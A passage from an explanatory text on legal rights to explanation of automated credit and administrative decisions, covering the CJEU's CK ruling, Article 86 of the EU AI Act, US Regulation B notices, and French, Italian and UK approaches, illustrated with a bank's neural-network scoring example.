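In 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the law. The City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce this ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough, so CK sued again. Vienna's administrative court then asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert listed, as a minimum:

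- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as her date of birth and address;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value she had received for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted the scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, as a check on the agency's answer. A patient person could have recalculated CK's score from all this information. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR requires this much disclosure.

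### What the Court held

The CJEU held that CK can demand a concise, intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard by itself. The agency can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse.

The judges reached this conclusion partly by comparing translations of the GDPR. The English version uses "meaningful", while other versions use words for useful, relevant or important. The judges decided that these meanings complement one another, so the information must be both relevant to the decision and understandable to the person.

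Much of the standard concerns a local explanation. CK must be able to understand which of her data the agency used, and the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The "procedure and principles" describe how the system works, but only as the agency applied them to her. The standard doesn't give her a general right to learn how the agency's scores differ between two districts.

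The words "actually applied" also make fidelity a legal requirement. They should rule out explanations like those Lakkaraju and Bastani showed to law students, which replaced race and gender with more acceptable facts. But the Court did not set a minimum fidelity or say how to measure it.

If the agency believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much CK may see, so a judge may examine a formula that CK never sees. The Court found that an Austrian rule that generally denied people access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR.

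The bank could tell its applicant what would have changed the result. She scored 0.52 and needed 0.60. According to the LIME formula described earlier, she could have reached 0.60 with about 2,700 less debt (0.08 ÷ 0.03 = 2.67 thousand) or with eight more years at her address (0.08 ÷ 0.01 = 8). LIME may be wrong about changes this large, so the bank should run the altered applications through the network before telling her.

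Once the bank has done this, its statement about those changes is exact, even if nobody understands the network. But if the network also lowered her score for living in the south, the statement about debt would still be true, and she would not know she had a much better reason to complain.

The ruling also guides other national courts that face a similar issue, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Regulators have enforced the same duty. In 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 because it had automatically rejected credit card applications from people with good credit and then failed to explain the rejections adequately when the applicants asked. The fine does not establish how much detail would have been enough.

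### When a loan officer makes the decision

The right that CK relied on covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. A bank might try to avoid it by having a loan officer approve each refusal. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU had partly closed this loophole by ruling that a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The right may still not apply if the officer really weighs the score against other evidence.

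Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more of these cases. RGPD's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* reproduces the text, which applies to decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems. The decision must also significantly affect someone who believes it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk systems, includes those that assess people's creditworthiness, so the bank would have to explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision, even if an officer made it. Article 86 doesn't apply where other EU law already gives the person this right.

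Explaining the network's role is different from explaining how the network works. The bank might answer that the network produces a score, that officers usually follow it, and that debt and tenancy counted most in this case. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that an explanation under Article 86 must let people challenge the decision effectively. (BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, campaigned for the article.)

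The date Article 86 takes effect is hard to determine. On a plain reading, it has applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general starting date. But in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. The European Commission's *Article 86* page, however, places the article in Chapter IX, which the Omnibus did not postpone as a whole. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, also shows the general date as unchanged.

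A bank could still argue that the article has no effect yet, because the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. The bank also has a stronger argument. Under the European Union's amended Article 111, the Act covers high-risk systems that were already in use before Chapter III's starting date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If the bank leaves its network alone, the applicant may have no right under Article 86 for years. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

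### American refusal letters

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It isn't enough to say that her score was too low.

These adverse-action notices can be very brief. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not explain how or why a fact counted against her, so a notice may list "length of residence" without saying that it was too short. But the reasons must be facts that the lender actually considered, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason.

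The commentary allows more than one way to choose the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant with people who only just passed, or with all applicants, and report the facts on which she fell furthest below the average. Here are some invented figures for a scoring system that awards points:

| Fact | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
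| Debt | 20 | 28 | 35 |
| Tenancy | 10 | 22 | 24 |

Compared with people who barely passed, she is 8 points short on debt and 12 on tenancy, so tenancy is the main reason. Debt becomes the main reason when she is compared with everyone, because she is then 15 points short on debt and 14 on tenancy. Both answers are lawful and accurate, because they answer questions about different comparison groups. SHAP values also depend on the comparison group.

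A neural network doesn't award separate points for each fact, so a lender that uses one needs an attribution method to find the reasons, and these methods have the weaknesses described earlier. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned lenders that they could not excuse a vague notice by saying their model was too complex to explain. The bureau withdrew much of its guidance in 2025, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the regulation itself.

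Congress wanted these notices to discourage discrimination and to teach people where their credit fell short. They may be better at teaching than at discouraging discrimination. A letter that lists "length of residence" gives the applicant something to work on, but she can't tell from it whether the lender treats southerners differently.

### Explaining the rule to citizens and judges

French and Italian judges have asked public authorities to explain more than why an algorithm produced one result. In decision 2018-765 DC, France's Constitutional Council upheld part of a law that let authorities make more decisions about individuals by algorithm alone, because of several safeguards. An authority has to reveal that it used an algorithm and, on request, describe the algorithm's main features. If it can't describe how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it can't base a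 decision on the algorithm alone. When someone appeals, the authority must reconsider the decision without relying only on the algorithm.

The Council added that the authority must control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person in detail, and in a form she can understand, how the algorithm handled her case. It concluded that no authority may base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

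The ban covers systems that revise their own rules, so it still allows some machine learning. The weights of the bank's network stay fixed after training, and a public authority could approve each new version of such a network before using it. But a fixed network can be just as hard to explain as one that keeps learning, while a simple regression that updates every night might be easy to explain at any given moment. The ban ensures that someone knows which version made the decision, but if that version is a large network, the authority may well be unable to explain it in detail.

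In judgment 2270 of 2019, Italy's Council of State ruled on an older kind of software, which had assigned teachers to posts without regard to their preferences, sometimes far from home. Nobody could explain to the teachers how it had done so, and the judges found this lack of explanation serious enough to invalidate the procedure. Desantis (2019), in *L'algoritmo nelle procedure valutative della P.A*, writes that the judges regarded the algorithm as an administrative act in computer form, whose rule people must be able to know. The technical formula therefore needs an explanation that translates it into the legal rule behind it, so that citizens and judges can understand it.

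Italian judges have kept this standard. In a case note, Sforna describes a farm owner in the province of Salerno who challenged a public agency's recalculation of his claims for mountain farming payments. The court again stressed that people must be able to fully know a rule written in something other than legal language.

The Italian standard requires a global explanation, since the rule for assigning teachers applies to all of them. That requirement makes sense for software that officials commissioned to carry out a policy. Someone decided how to rank the teachers, a programmer turned that decision into code, and translating the code recovers it. But nobody wrote a rule penalizing short tenancies before training the bank's network. A translator would first have to discover what the network does, as ARC tried to do with its 432-weight model, and might not find anything that reads like a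 legal rule.

### Local and global explanations in practice

In 2020, the UK Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute published more practical guidance, *Explaining decisions made with AI*. It describes tools for explaining both individual decisions and a model's overall behaviour. The guidance isn't legally binding, and the regulator put it under review after a new data law in 2025.

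It also separates six things people may want explained: the reasons for a decision, who is responsible for it, which data went into it, what the organisation did to make it fair, how accurate and safe the system is, and what effects the decision may have. The bank could use a local explanation to give the applicant the reasons for its decision, but it would need aggregate figures to show her how accurate the network is. For fairness, the guidance suggests telling people how the system treated others like them, for instance by checking whether a similar person of a different ethnicity would have received the same decision. The bank could run the same check for district.

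The guidance advises organisations to consider readable models first, to use an opaque one only after weighing its risks, and to supplement it with tools that explain its results. Rudin's advice is similar but stricter.

### Why the right to contest a decision doesn't settle the matter

The CJEU justifies its standard on the grounds that the GDPR lets people express their point of view and contest a decision, which they can't do properly unless they understand the reasons for it. Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual for businesses from Austria's social affairs ministry, adds that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

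The chance to correct errors is a good reason to insist on plain words for the applicant. If her letter mentions a short tenancy but she has lived at the same address for nine years, she can prove that the bank has the wrong date. A file of weights would not have helped her find the error. None of these rules requires a short account that reproduces a complex system almost perfectly, so Rao's claim that regulators cannot have such accounts would not make the rules unworkable, even if it were sound.

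The Court held only that a complex formula, by itself, was the wrong thing to give CK. It did not hold that a formula explains nothing, so ARC, or a physicist who thinks a tested theory needs no explanation in simpler terms, could agree with the whole judgment.

Under the GDPR, a data protection authority can also obtain all the information it needs for its work, however technical. Under the EU's 2026 amendments, the EU AI Office can order companies to provide access and explanations for the AI systems it supervises, and can appoint outside experts and auditors to help. It mainly supervises systems built on a company's own general-purpose models, so national authorities would normally supervise the bank's network.

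Those authorities would need more than the letters the bank sends to applicants. Suppose the bank refuses 560 of every 1,000 southerners and sends each an accurate, intelligible explanation that mentions a short tenancy. Each could check her own dates and decide whether to complain, but the 560 letters together would not show how much of the 18-point gap short tenancies caused.
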